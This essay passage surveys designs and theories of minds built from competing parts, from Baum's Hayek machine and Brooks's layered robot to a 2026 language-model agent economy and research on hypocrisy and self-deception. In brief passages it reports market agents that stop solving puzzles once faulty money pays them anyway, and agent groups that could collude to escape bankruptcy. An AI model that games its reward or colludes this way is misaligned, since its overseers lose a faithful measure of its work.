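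The agents began as random code. They trained on small problems first, then on larger ones as they improved. Within a few hundred thousand problems they could copy templates of 100 blocks almost every time, and in the best run they solved nearly 90 per cent of problems with 200 blocks and three colours. Hundreds of agents acted in turn on a single problem, each making tens of moves.

Three types of agent emerged without a designer specifying them. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy. About a thousand "stackers" shuffled the other blocks and added some to the copy, each in its own way. "Closers" declared the job finished. Most bids were higher when the agent's moves would leave more correct blocks, so the stacker that made the most progress usually won. When wrong blocks prevented any progress, the stackers' bids stayed low and a cleaner won.

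Baum and Durdanovic had given the agents a function that counts the correct blocks. Without it, the agents evolved an approximation and solved problems with about 50 blocks. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning solved problems with about eight blocks with the function and four without it, even though the experimenters told it when it had finished. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs and has no market, reliably solved problems with no more than four or five blocks.

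The method did less well on other puzzles. In Rush Hour, a game about freeing a car from a traffic jam, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles across all runs, but never more than nine with the same set of agents. On a Rubik's cube, it learned to place about ten of the small cubes in order, then stopped improving when the next useful piece of code was too long to arise by mutation. A market can show which agents helped, but the method also needs a way to produce good new ones.

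### Whether the agents want different things

A Hayek agent survives by making money, whether or not the puzzle gets solved. The runs with faulty money are good evidence that this aim differs from the designer's, because agents selected only for solving puzzles would have had no reason to stop solving them when free money appeared. While the rules hold, they make the two aims coincide. The Hayek machine's designer has therefore made the conflict of aims harmless, whereas Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates are useful because their aims are opposed.

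It is less clear that any single agent has a goal. Like the scavenger's detectors, each agent does not change during its life, and only the population adjusts, through bankruptcy and mutation.

The market speeds up learning by showing which of hundreds of actions deserve credit for a distant reward. Prices would be unnecessary in a system that could calculate each part's contribution directly, which is roughly how most modern neural networks learn.

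### Layers in a robot

Robots face a different difficulty, because the world can change while an auction among their parts is running. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most researchers in the mid-1980s divided a robot's control into three steps. A sensing system turned sensor signals into a model of the world, a planning system used the model to make a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan. A robot built this way can do nothing until every step works, and a mistake in the model affects both the plan and its execution.

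Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided control by behaviour instead. He listed eight levels of competence:

- Level 0: avoid contact with objects.
- Level 1: wander without hitting things.
- Level 2: explore, by heading for distant places that look reachable.
- Level 3: build a map and plan routes.
- Level 4: notice changes in the surroundings.
- Level 5: reason about identifiable objects and do tasks with them.
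- Level 6: make and carry out plans that change the world.
- Level 7: reason about how objects behave, and adjust plans to suit.

An engineer builds and tests a complete control system for level 0, then leaves it unchanged and adds a layer for level 1 on top, and so on. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because each layer subsumes, or takes over, the roles of the layers below it when it needs control.

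Each layer consists of simple modules that send short messages along wires and share no memory. A higher layer can suppress or inhibit a lower one. Suppression replaces a module's incoming messages with different ones for a fixed time, while inhibition blocks its outgoing messages for a fixed time. The lower layer keeps running, so if the higher layer fails to produce a command in time, the robot falls back on simpler behaviour.

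### What the robot did

Brooks's robot was about 17 inches wide and 30 inches tall, with twelve sonar sensors and two cameras. Most of its computing ran on a separate machine, connected by radio. Brooks had finished levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2. The vision program for level 2 was not ready, so the robot used sonar to find open corridors.

At level 0, one module stops the robot if something is directly ahead. Another treats every nearby object as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance. A third makes the robot move when the total push is large enough. With only these modules, the robot moved to an open space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives.

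At level 1, a module called Wander picks a new direction about every ten seconds. Another, called Avoid, adds this direction to the push from nearby objects. The combined command steers the robot and suppresses the simpler escape command from level 0. If Wander pulls the robot north with a strength of 4 units and an obstacle pushes it west with a strength of 3, the robot heads about 37 degrees west of north. So the layers sometimes compromise instead of competing for sole control, much as the simulated animals did by summing their action values.

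At level 2, the robot picks a distant point and heads for it, and the commands for this trip suppress its random wandering. When people walked in front of the robot, it went around them and continued to its goal, squeezing through narrow gaps where necessary.

Adding forces can also produce a deadlock. Sonar errors sometimes led the robot to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. If the goal pulls the robot north with a strength of 4 and the wall pushes it south with a strength of 4, the total is zero and the robot stops. Brooks added a module that starts a search for a new goal when the robot has been idle for a few seconds, without having to decide which force should prevail.

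### Why there was no central model

Brooks wanted the robot to keep working when sensors failed or gave inconsistent readings. If every reading has to fit into one model, someone must decide in advance how to reconcile them. In a layered robot, each layer can use the readings that suit its job and ignore the rest. The robot also doesn't have to decide early which goal to pursue, because several layers can work on their goals at once and the wiring determines which command gets through. Brooks gives the example of a robot inspecting a railway line. When a train approaches, getting off the track becomes far more important than checking the last ten sleepers, but the robot still has to keep its balance as it moves.

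The design has no central model, but parts of it do build models. One level 0 module produces a simple map of obstacles around the robot, and level 3 is devoted to mapping. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks later described robots of this general type that used representations, plans and goals, though not in their traditional central role.

### Whether layers could reach abstract thought

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist Kirsh (1991) asks how far this approach can go. Kirsh describes Brooks as holding that about 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts, and that researchers won't understand the rest until they understand that 97 per cent. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argues that conventional computers have misled researchers about thought, and that intelligence in living things works completely differently.

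Kirsh agrees that a creature can do a surprising amount by responding to the right cues. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, the shapes of the pieces determine where each one goes, and a correct placement never has to be undone, so the player can look instead of planning. But this works only when what the creature currently perceives is enough to rule out bad choices. Making tea for guests depends on how many people are coming and whether there are enough cups. Predicting what another person will do, taking advice and preparing for a distant danger also depend on things out of view. Kirsh argues that these tasks require concepts, which let a person recognise the same thing from different angles, store facts about it and imagine it in other circumstances.

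Kirsh argues that a fixed ranking of desires stops working as a robot's desires multiply. A simple robot could choose a snack by acting on its strongest need, with hunger ranked above thirst and thirst above appearance. But suppose a bowl of unpleasant porridge scores 10 for filling the stomach and 1 for taste, while a voucher for a five-course lunch scores 9 and 10. A robot that always puts hunger first will take the porridge. To choose the lunch, it has to weigh its desires against one another, and Kirsh thinks it can do this flexibly only if it can represent them and reason about them.

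This objection is strong against fixed priorities but weaker against competition in general. Brooks's Avoid module already weighs a goal against an obstacle, as the simulated animals weighed their needs. But neither could work out why a voucher is worth having, which is the harder part of the example. Brooks's 1986 results stopped at level 2, so they could not show that the same method would reach level 7. Later designers often put a slow planner above fast reactive layers, the kind of design Gat's title refers to. Language models also count against Brooks's order of work, because engineers built systems that reason in words before they had robots as agile as insects.

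Brooks writes that a robot will often have several goals, "some conflicting", and each layer does steer the robot toward a different result. Level 0 on its own would keep the robot in an empty space forever, while level 2 sends it across the room. But the layers don't learn, and they gain nothing when they prevail. The designer gave them separate jobs because each was easier to build and test alone, and wired in which one would prevail. The opposition is like that between the scavenger's detectors, except that faster computers would not remove the reason for it, because a robot that plans well still benefits from a simple layer that stops it when the planner fails.

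### Subordinates that stay in conflict

None of these three designs includes a general rule for what should happen when two parts keep opposing each other. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, proposed one in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He describes a mind as a large collection of simple agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. Some agents manage others and compete with agents at their own level. His rule, the principle of noncompromise, is that the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals.

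His main example is a child playing with blocks. An agent called Play manages Builder, which makes towers, and Wrecker, which knocks them down. Play's rivals include Eat and Sleep. Suppose Play has a strength of 8 and Eat has 5, and Play loses 1 unit for every minute Builder and Wrecker conflict. After four minutes Play's strength is down to 4, so Eat takes over and the child leaves the blocks to look for food.

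The rule limits how much time a deadlock can waste, and it needs no judge to decide which subordinate is right. It works at a higher level than Brooks's idle detector but has a similar effect. The rule could also end useful disagreements too soon. In Brush and colleagues' model of monkeys, stubborn conflict improved the group's information because it delayed the decision. Minsky offered the rule as a hypothesis about minds, not as a program with measured results, so no experiment shows which effect would be larger.

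Builder and Wrecker have conflicting aims, since a tower can't be both standing and in pieces. They can still take turns, and Wrecker benefits from waiting because a taller tower makes a better crash. Eat and Play compete for the child's hands and attention, which remain limited no matter how clever the child becomes, so this kind of competition lasts longer than one that only saves computation.

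### Competition in present-day systems

Edge's essay on overlapping solutions contrasts the brain with machines, arguing that a car can't be conflicted about which way to turn. Brooks's robot could be conflicted in a limited sense, because several of its modules sent conflicting commands to the same wheels. The essay also recommends that programmers stop looking for the single best way to solve a problem and build systems with several competing ways. Most programmers have taken a different approach, usually training one large network on one measure of error. The training method calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error, which serves the same purpose as Holland's and Baum's payments without any buying and selling.

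Some competition remains inside such a network. The last step of a language model is much like Pandemonium's, and in both, the candidates gain nothing by winning. For every possible next word or piece of a word, the model multiplies a set of internal signals by weights and adds up the results. Candidates with higher totals are more likely to appear.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built an economy like Baum's in which every agent is the same language model with different instructions. One part of an agent's instructions determines when it may bid, and another determines what it does if it wins. Each agent's bid is fixed from the start. A newcomer bids slightly more than its rivals the first time it is eligible, so that the system tries it at least once. The system makes modified copies of successful agents and replaces bankrupt ones with versions meant to correct their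 faults.

On a set of mathematics problems, agents limited to short answers improved from 15.9 per cent correct to 57.0 per cent in the best run. The same model working alone without those limits scored 51.9 per cent. But the average over runs was only 43.9 per cent, so a typical economy of agents did worse than the single agent.

The results were better on questions about company finances, where each agent could use only one of four research tools. Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered.

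| System | Average correct on finance questions |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0% |
| Full economy | 52.5% |
| Economy without auctions | 48.0% |
| Economy without copies of successful agents | 33.5% |
| Economy without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the score by 4.5 points, while removing either source of new agents lowered it by at least 19. The benefit seems to come mostly from revising the agents' instructions and less from competition over who acts next. But competition did protect specialists. When the experimenters added an agent with access to all the tools, its descendants multiplied briefly and then died off until only one such agent was left, while the number of specialists kept growing.

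The agents' aims are similar to those in the Hayek machine, and the economy has a similar weakness. Bankruptcy removes a single agent that keeps bidding more than its work is worth, but Qi and colleagues point out that a group of colluding agents is harder to remove, because payments within the group cancel out. The group can survive as long as it takes in at least as much as it pays to outsiders, and it might even become a monopoly. After training, the experimenters switch off all payments and keep the bids fixed, so agents gain nothing by winning and the auction only selects the next action.

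Mixture-of-experts models look more like a mind with rival parts. Many large language models use this design to save computation. Some of their layers contain smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each piece of text. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The experts compete for text in the sense that choosing one usually excludes another.

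Training adjusts the router and all the experts to reduce the same error, so their aims do not conflict. Suppose the router gives one expert a share of 0.625 and another a share of 0.375, their outputs are 10 and 2, and the correct result is 8. The combined output is 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 2 = 7, which is too low. Training therefore raises both outputs, even the 10, which is already above 8. If each expert were trained to reduce its own error, the first expert's output would move down towards 8.

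Designers often add a penalty when the router sends too much text to a few experts, but this penalty is also part of the whole network's objective. The experts would have conflicting aims only under a different training rule, such as one that rewarded each expert for the amount of text it received. Training could then reinforce an expert for attracting text that another expert would have handled better.

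## Hypocrisy and self-deception in people

When people explain why they acted, the explanation comes from the parts of the brain that produce speech. Those parts may have little information about how the rest of the brain reached its decision. Kurzban uses this gap to explain hypocrisy. Some psychologists think the gap is useful, because people can give a flattering account of themselves more convincingly if they don't know the full story.

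### Explaining what the other hand did

The clearest evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere controls the opposite hand and receives visual input from the opposite side of the point where the person is looking. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech. An experimenter can show a picture to one hemisphere alone by flashing it on one side for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for the person to look towards it.

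In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes the best-known split-brain result. He and Joseph LeDoux showed a bird's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowstorm to the right. From a set of smaller pictures, the patient's right hand picked a chicken and the left hand picked a shovel, so each hemisphere had made a sensible match. When they asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel, the patient replied that it was for cleaning out a chicken shed. The left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had no information about the snow.

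Psychologists call it confabulation when someone gives a false explanation without intending to deceive. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux et al., 2020) describes a patient who could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. When the experimenter showed the command "stand up" to his right hemisphere, he stood. Asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." His hemispheres also gave different answers about the job he wanted. He said "draftsman" aloud, but his left hand picked out Scrabble letters that spelled "race car driver".

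Gazzaniga calls the source of the invented reasons the interpreter, and thinks it works in ordinary brains too. In one test, a light appears at the top of a screen 80 per cent of the time and at the bottom otherwise, in random order. Someone who always guesses "top" will be right 80 per cent of the time. People look for a pattern instead, guess "top" on 80 per cent of trials, and are right only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The right hemisphere of a split-brain patient settles on "top", as a rat does, while the left keeps trying to work out the sequence. Gazzaniga believes the search for reasons is useful elsewhere, because someone who works out why an event happened can cope better if it happens again.

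Later research casts doubt on the idea that the two hemispheres are completely isolated after surgery. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, report that patients can say where a flash appeared and point to it with either hand, wherever it falls in their field of view. Some information may cross through deeper connections that the surgeons left intact. One hemisphere may also detect tiny eye or face movements that the other produces. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) reports that one patient's automatic comparisons between the two sides seemed split, while his deliberate ones seemed unified.

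These findings make it uncertain whether such a patient has one mind or two, but the patient who gave the chicken shed explanation still stated a false reason with no sign of doubt. Concluding that other people do the same is a bigger step, because in an intact brain the corpus callosum could carry the real reason to the hemisphere that speaks.

### The press secretary

In *Modularity and the Social Mind* (2007), Robert Kurzban and Athena Aktipis argue that the mind consists of many modules and that different modules can hold contradictory information. They call some of these modules the social cognitive interface. These modules manage how a person appears to others by maintaining a favourable picture of the person that other people will accept, whether or not it is the most accurate one available.

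In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010), Kurzban says the part of the mind that speaks is like a government's press secretary, who defends decisions made in meetings he or she may not have attended. Ignorance can even help, since a press secretary who has never heard of a scandal can deny it sincerely.

Jerry Fodor reviewed the book for the London Review of Books (2011). In his summary, the modules compete for control of what the press secretary announces, and the press secretary then tries to reconcile their contradictions, usually too late and without much success. Fodor also gives the Müller-Lyer illusion as a simple example of how a mind can hold contradictory information. Two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and one still looks longer to a person who has measured them and knows they are equal.

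Suppose a man sincerely tells his friends that he is an excellent driver, but takes the train whenever the roads are icy because he has skidded twice. We might say that he is deceiving himself, which seems to require that he both know the truth and not know it. The modular account avoids this paradox because the processes that choose how he travels use his memory of the skids, while the processes that describe him to his friends do not. There may be no single answer to what he "really" believes about his driving.

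The man's two sets of processes can have the same goals, but they use different information. Both serve him, since the memory of the skids keeps him out of ditches and the boast keeps his friends' good opinion. In earlier cases, such as the planner and the doer, the person would have gained if the parts had shared their information. Here sharing could make him worse off, because he would have to either give up the boast or lie knowingly.

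### The dispute over modularity

Fodor rejected the idea that the whole mind consists of modules, because people combine their beliefs. Someone who believes that it is raining and that the umbrella is at the office can put the two together and decide to wait. In his view, combining beliefs requires an executive, and a bundle of modules that hardly communicate does not have one.

Fodor also disputes one of Kurzban's arguments for modules. People's preferences depend on context, so a person may like coffee, but not while drinking tea. Kurzban suggests that separate modules for different contexts, which can switch on and off, would be simpler than a long list of preferences. Fodor replies that the modules would be no simpler. With five drinks, four times of day and three kinds of company, the list would have 60 entries and the alternative would need 60 modules.

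Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition*, reply that such critics are attacking Fodor's 1983 definition, not the one evolutionary psychologists now use. Ilie and Jaeggi note that Fodor expected a module to be isolated, to work quickly and automatically, to occupy a fixed place in the brain and to break down in a characteristic way. The newer definition requires only specialisation, so a system for detecting threats can count as a module even though it probably has to combine signals about movement with memory and emotion.

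The newer definition answers Fodor's point about combining beliefs, since one module could specialise in drawing conclusions from what others produce. But it also weakens the explanation of hypocrisy, because if modules can share information freely, the modules that produce speech could have access to the reasons a person acted. Critics such as Bolhuis and colleagues (cited by Ilie and Jaeggi) point out that the brain has extensive connections and feedback loops that combine information from many sources.

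A Times Higher Education review of Kurzban's book calls his theory a pandemonium model, in which nothing weighs up the modules' responses and circumstances determine which one prevails. Selfridge's Pandemonium, however, had a part that compared the demons' signals and chose the strongest. A mind with no way at all to compare its modules' responses would have trouble doing one thing at a time.

The press-secretary account doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. It requires restricted access only between the processes that choose an action and those that explain it, which Fodor could accept while still believing in a central executive. Showing that perception or language is modular therefore does little to support the account. The evidence has to come from cases in which people's descriptions of their conduct don't match what they did.

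### Flipping a coin and ignoring it

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson et al., 1997) reports studies in which each student had to assign one task to herself and another to a fictitious second participant. One task offered a reward and the other was dull. In the first study, which did not mention morality, 16 of 20 students took the better task, though only one later called this the moral choice.

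In the second study, the students could flip a coin to decide, and 10 of the 20 did. Nine of the ten who didn't flip took the better task, and so did nine of the ten who flipped. If all ten flippers had followed the coin, the chance of nine or more getting the better task would have been 11 in 1,024, or about 1 per cent. About five of the ten would normally lose a fair flip, so roughly four of those five must have ignored the result or interpreted it in their own favour.

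A student who flips a coin with no labels can easily decide afterward that heads meant "me". In *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson and colleagues used a clearly labeled coin to rule this out. The outcome was still unfair, but it became fair when the experimenters sat the students in front of a mirror to make them more aware of themselves. Batson and colleagues conclude that people keep a moral image of themselves by not comparing what they do with their own standards, a comparison that the mirror prompted.

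But when the experimenters had not mentioned moral standards beforehand, self-awareness led students to adjust their standards to fit what they had done, and they acted less morally. Bringing conflicting information together can thus change either side of the conflict.

Some explanations of these results are more flattering than others. Students who took the better task after flipping a coin rated their action as more moral than those who took it without flipping. Batson and colleagues tested in 2002 whether this was only because some of them had won the flip honestly, and found no support for that explanation. Some students may also have flipped in good faith, then ignored the result when they lost. The philosopher Sie notes that people readily let go of moral principles when following them requires too much sacrifice. Such students would have had an ordinary conflict between fairness and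 self-interest, rather than only pretending to be fair.

The experiments are good evidence that people want to look fair while avoiding the sacrifices fairness requires. They are weaker evidence for a separate "press secretary" module. A student who has just read "other" on a labelled coin has the information about what happened. She may fail to use it, but a single system that skips an unwelcome comparison would produce the same behaviour as two modules that cannot make it.

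### Judging oneself while remembering digits

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2008) looked more directly at how people excuse themselves, in an experiment the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes in *Working to ignore our vice* (2008). Participants could either take a short, easy survey and leave a long set of mathematics and mental rotation problems to the next person, or let a computer assign the tasks at random. The instructions mentioned that some people consider random assignment fairest. Even so, 93 per cent gave themselves the easy survey.

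They then rated how fairly they had acted on a seven-point scale. Another group watched someone else, secretly working with the experimenter, make the same choice and rated that person. People judged the choice more leniently when it was their own. But the difference disappeared among participants who had to remember a string of seven digits while they answered. Northeastern University (2008), where both researchers worked, quotes Valdesolo as saying that these participants judged their own act to be as unfair as the same act by another person.

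Schwitzgebel uses the result to decide between two accounts of rationalisation. People might excuse themselves automatically and find reasons afterwards, or they might first judge their own act as they would anyone's and then have to work to excuse it. Remembering digits uses up the capacity for that work, so the result favours the second account. It also counts against the idea that the speech system, the "press secretary", simply stores a flattering self-image and lacks the embarrassing facts. If that were so, distraction shouldn't make people harsher on themselves. The participants seem to have had an unflattering judgement available and to have needed spare capacity to replace it.

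*Limited capacity to lie* (2014) found a similar effect on dishonesty. Participants rolled a die three times in private and reported the results, knowing that only one roll would determine their pay. On that roll, people given an easy memory task reported suspiciously high numbers, while people given a demanding one reported numbers consistent with honest rolls.

*When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025) complicates this account. It reports an experiment in which 150 students judged misdeeds in short scenarios, some committed by themselves and some by others. Hypocrisy was measured by how much more leniently they judged themselves. One group first memorised a mixed string of digits and letters. A second did a tiring exercise in which they named the type colour of colour words, such as "red" printed in blue. A control group memorised a string of one repeated character.

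| Group | Extra leniency towards oneself |
|---|---|
| Control | 0.50 |
| Difficult string to remember | 0.03 |
| Tiring exercise | 1.01 |

The memory task almost removed the double standard, as in 2008, but the tiring exercise doubled it. If excusing oneself takes effort, tired people should do less of it. The paper suggests that people can't rationalise while their memory is busy, while tiredness weakens the self-control that limits hypocrisy. That is possible, but an account with one mechanism for decreases and another for increases could fit almost any result. In further studies, the memory task too increased the double standard when participants were in a bad mood.

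The basic leniency may also be less reliable than it looked. In *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (2024), Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel repeated a 2007 experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno, which tested whether people excuse members of their own group as they excuse themselves. The replication had 610 participants, compared with 76 in the original. The experimenters put people into meaningless groups, supposedly according to whether they overestimated or underestimated the number of dots on a screen. The original findings did not reappear. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, participants generally thought that members of the other group had assigned the tasks just as fairly as they had themselves. Only people who identified strongly with their group favoured it.

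A second experiment, with 606 Democrats and Republicans, did find that people rated political opponents' choices as less fair. Neither experiment included a memory task, so the 2024 paper doesn't directly test the 2008 result. But a memory task can only remove leniency if people show it in the first place. The new version ran online, where participants may have had less need to defend themselves than in a laboratory.

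### Believing one's own falsehoods

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, give a different reason why people might hold false beliefs about themselves. They argue that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, since conscious liars give themselves away. Their speaker believes something false, whereas Kurzban's is mainly ignorant of how decisions come about.

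Lying takes mental effort, since the liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story. According to Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Trivers attributes the signs of lying mostly to this effort. Liars pause longer, speak in a higher voice, and blink and fidget less because they are controlling themselves too tightly. Someone who believes the story doesn't produce these signs. Von Hippel and Trivers add that believing it also avoids the effort and may reduce the punishment if the truth comes out, since people are more forgiving of an honest mistake.

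The claim about effort seems to contradict the experiment with seven digits, in which people needed spare mental capacity to take a favourable view of themselves. Both can be true if people make the effort to persuade themselves beforehand. Someone might spend an evening persuading herself that she deserves a promotion and then find the interview easier.

An example with invented numbers shows what the benefit depends on. A builder is bidding for a job slightly beyond her skill. If she is honest about this, she gains and loses nothing. If the client believes she can do it, she gains 10 units. If the client catches her lying, she loses 20. If she believes her own claim throughout, she plans the work badly and loses 4. She could also be divided, with her speech following the false belief and her planning following the truth, so that she quietly hires help. We can assume for now that a sincere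 speaker never gives herself away.

| Chance that the client detects a conscious lie | Conscious lie | Builder believes it throughout | Only her speech reflects the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 30% | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 60% | −8 | 6 | 10 |

If the client can't detect lies, lying consciously works as well as having a divided mind and better than being sincerely mistaken. Sincere belief works better than lying once the chance of detection exceeds about 13 per cent, and honesty works better than lying once it exceeds 33 per cent.

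This is a different kind of objection to the argument for unity, which assumes that a single maximiser can copy whatever a divided mind does. The builder who knows the truth can copy the divided builder's words, but she may not be able to copy the relaxed voice that comes with believing them. Her client responds to her state of mind as well as her words. More computation helps only if it lets her control every sign of lying.

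The last column assumes that the builder hides her doubts perfectly, but they may show. The client might ask, for example, why she is phoning other contractors. If such slips expose her 20 per cent of the time, the divided mind scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is less than the 6 she would get from believing her claim throughout. So von Hippel and Trivers's argument supports a divided mind only when the part that retains the truth can act on it without being noticed; otherwise, the best persuader is a unified mind that believes the false claim.

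### Tests with essays, interviews and debates

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, asked 306 people online to write about a man named Mark, with a bonus for being persuasive. Some had to make him seem likeable, others unlikeable, and the rest could write what they thought. Before writing, they watched short videos of him and could stop after any of them. For some, the early videos showed mostly good behaviour and the later ones mostly bad, while for others the order was reversed.

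People offered a bonus for making Mark seem likeable stopped watching sooner if the videos that showed him in a good light came first. They also ended up with a higher opinion of him, and other participants found their essays more persuasive. The same happened in the other direction for people who had to make him seem unlikeable.

This supports the claim that people bias their search for information towards one side when they expect to persuade. But readers saw only written essays, so they could not have been responding to pauses or fidgeting. Conviction must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the writing more wholehearted. Also, a viewer who stops early never learns about Mark's bad behaviour, so no part of that viewer's mind holds the truth and there is no internal conflict to explain.

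Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019) comes closer to the theory because the persuasion took place face to face. Participants did a difficult mental task. The experimenters then told half of them they could earn money by convincing others that they had performed well. Before any conversations, everyone privately reported how well they thought they had done. People who expected to persuade others were significantly more confident than those who did not.

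More confident people might be more persuasive for another reason, such as being more able. To separate confidence from ability, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave participants feedback that was partly random. Of two people with the same score, one might get a better report by luck and become more confident. They found that this extra confidence made people more persuasive. Greater ability can't explain the effect, because the extra confidence came from luck.

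In one set of experiments, Soldà and colleagues (2020) found that participants overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others. When they could gather information about their performance, they searched in a way likely to bring good news. The extra confidence then made them more persuasive.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied the question outside the laboratory, at international debating competitions. Organisers assign each team at random to argue for or against a motion, so prior opinions can't explain which side a debater is on. The researchers asked debaters about facts related to the motion, with a reward for accuracy, and about their attitudes and their confidence in their side's case. On all three measures, debaters leaned towards their assigned side before the debate started.

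Because the sides were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that having to argue for a claim changes what people believe. It is less clear that the change helps them persuade others. Everyone at a competition knows that the sides are random, so a judge has no reason to treat a debater's sincerity as evidence. Debaters may convince themselves out of habit, because doing so helps them in other settings. They may also have spent their preparation time thinking of arguments for one side, which would shift anyone's opinion, even without an audience.

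### Comfort and the price of being wrong

The most common explanation of overconfidence is that it feels good, because it supports a pleasant self-image and reduces anxiety about the future. LeDoux and colleagues recall that researchers explained the split-brain patients' stories similarly. A person feels uneasy when he notices his body doing something he didn't intend, and a reason for the action relieves the unease.

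A desire for comfort can't explain the main result of Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment, because both groups had the same reason to feel good about their performance and only one expected to persuade anyone. But the experiment measures the extra confidence that comes from expecting to persuade, so comfort may still explain the confidence of people who have no such expectation. Both explanations can also be true, if evolution made flattering beliefs pleasant because they helped people persuade. Otherwise, there would need to be another reason why a desire for comfort survived natural selection, since it leads people into mistakes.

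In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011) propose instead that people sometimes speak to convince themselves. They point to the ritual quality of some affirmations and to the gap between what self-deceivers say and what they believe. Someone who repeats "I am completely over it" every morning without quite believing it is not yet sincere enough to fool a good listener. McKay and colleagues also criticise von Hippel and Trivers for not considering the moral discomfort of deceiving people or whether listeners will find self-deceived speech credible.

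False beliefs also have drawbacks. The overconfident builder who wins the contract then has to carry out the work. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports that the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks overconfidence may backfire in the long run. The laboratory tests end soon after the persuasion, so they measure the benefit of a false belief but almost none of its later harm. Mercier also rejects the term "self-deception", because it suggests that one part of a person deliberately fools another part that is the "self". Kurzban would agree about the term, but Trivers and von Hippel do not.

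### When listeners adapt

Listeners can also learn to discount sincerity. Suppose half of all builders are skilled, and every skilled builder sincerely claims to be. If 20 per cent of the unskilled ones do too, a sincere claim is true 83 per cent of the time (0.5 ÷ 0.6). If all the unskilled builders do, it is true only 50 per cent of the time, and a client learns nothing from it. A client who needs to be at least 70 per cent sure would stop trusting sincere builders once more than about 43 per cent of the unskilled ones believed they were skilled. Self-deception therefore works best when it is fairly rare, or when listeners are slow to notice how common it is.

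Self-deception helps people persuade others only when the audience can partly detect lies but can't easily check the facts. If a client can inspect a builder's last five houses, the builder's sincerity won't make a false claim about them convincing. Without an audience, a flattering belief only leads to worse decisions. And a speaker who can lie without any outward sign can keep an accurate view of the world and still say whatever is useful.

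A mind in any of these situations would not need to keep its speech and its decisions apart to be persuasive. Its speech might still be poorly informed, because reporting every step of a decision takes time and computation. Errors from this cause should go in both directions, so the mind would sometimes give itself too little credit. If its errors were consistently biased in its own favour, that would suggest that persuasion or comfort was involved. For the same reason, a difference between an AI system's stated judgements and its actions is not by itself evidence that it has anything like a press secretary.

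If the audience could read minds directly, the best design would change again. The client would see the divided builder's accurate plans as clearly as her words, and would treat her as a liar. Only a builder who believed the claim in every part of her mind could still pass as sincere, and she would lose the contract as soon as the client checked her skill.

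## The pizza committee

A person's choices alone can suggest a divided mind. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that a mind whose parts keep blocking one another need not waste anything. Economists usually try to describe an agent's choices with a single utility function, and writers on AI often claim that an agent without one must be wasting something, which would make such a mind badly designed. Wentworth's main example is a committee that changes its pizza only if every member agrees.

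The menu below comes from the sequel, *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), which reaches the opposite conclusion. David and John share one pizza. Sometimes someone offers to replace it with a different one. They accept if both prefer the new pizza, and otherwise keep theirs.

| Pizza | Worth to David | Worth to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
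| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

### Gaps in the committee's preferences

The five pizzas on the menu form ten pairs, and the committee ranks eight of them. Both members put sausage first and cheese last, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But they disagree about anchovy, which David ranks above both pepperoni and mushroom and John ranks below both. The committee therefore has incomplete preferences, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked without treating the two options as equally good.

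Incomplete preferences are different from cyclic ones. An agent with cyclic preferences might trade cheese for mushroom, mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for cheese. Someone could charge it a small fee for each trade and leave it with the same pizza and less money. Nobody can do this to David and John, because they only accept trades that are a gain for both of them. No series of such trades can lead back to a pizza they have given up.

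No single utility function describes the committee either. It never trades mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, so a utility function would have to give them the same number. The same is true of anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal numbers too, but the committee always trades mushroom for pepperoni.

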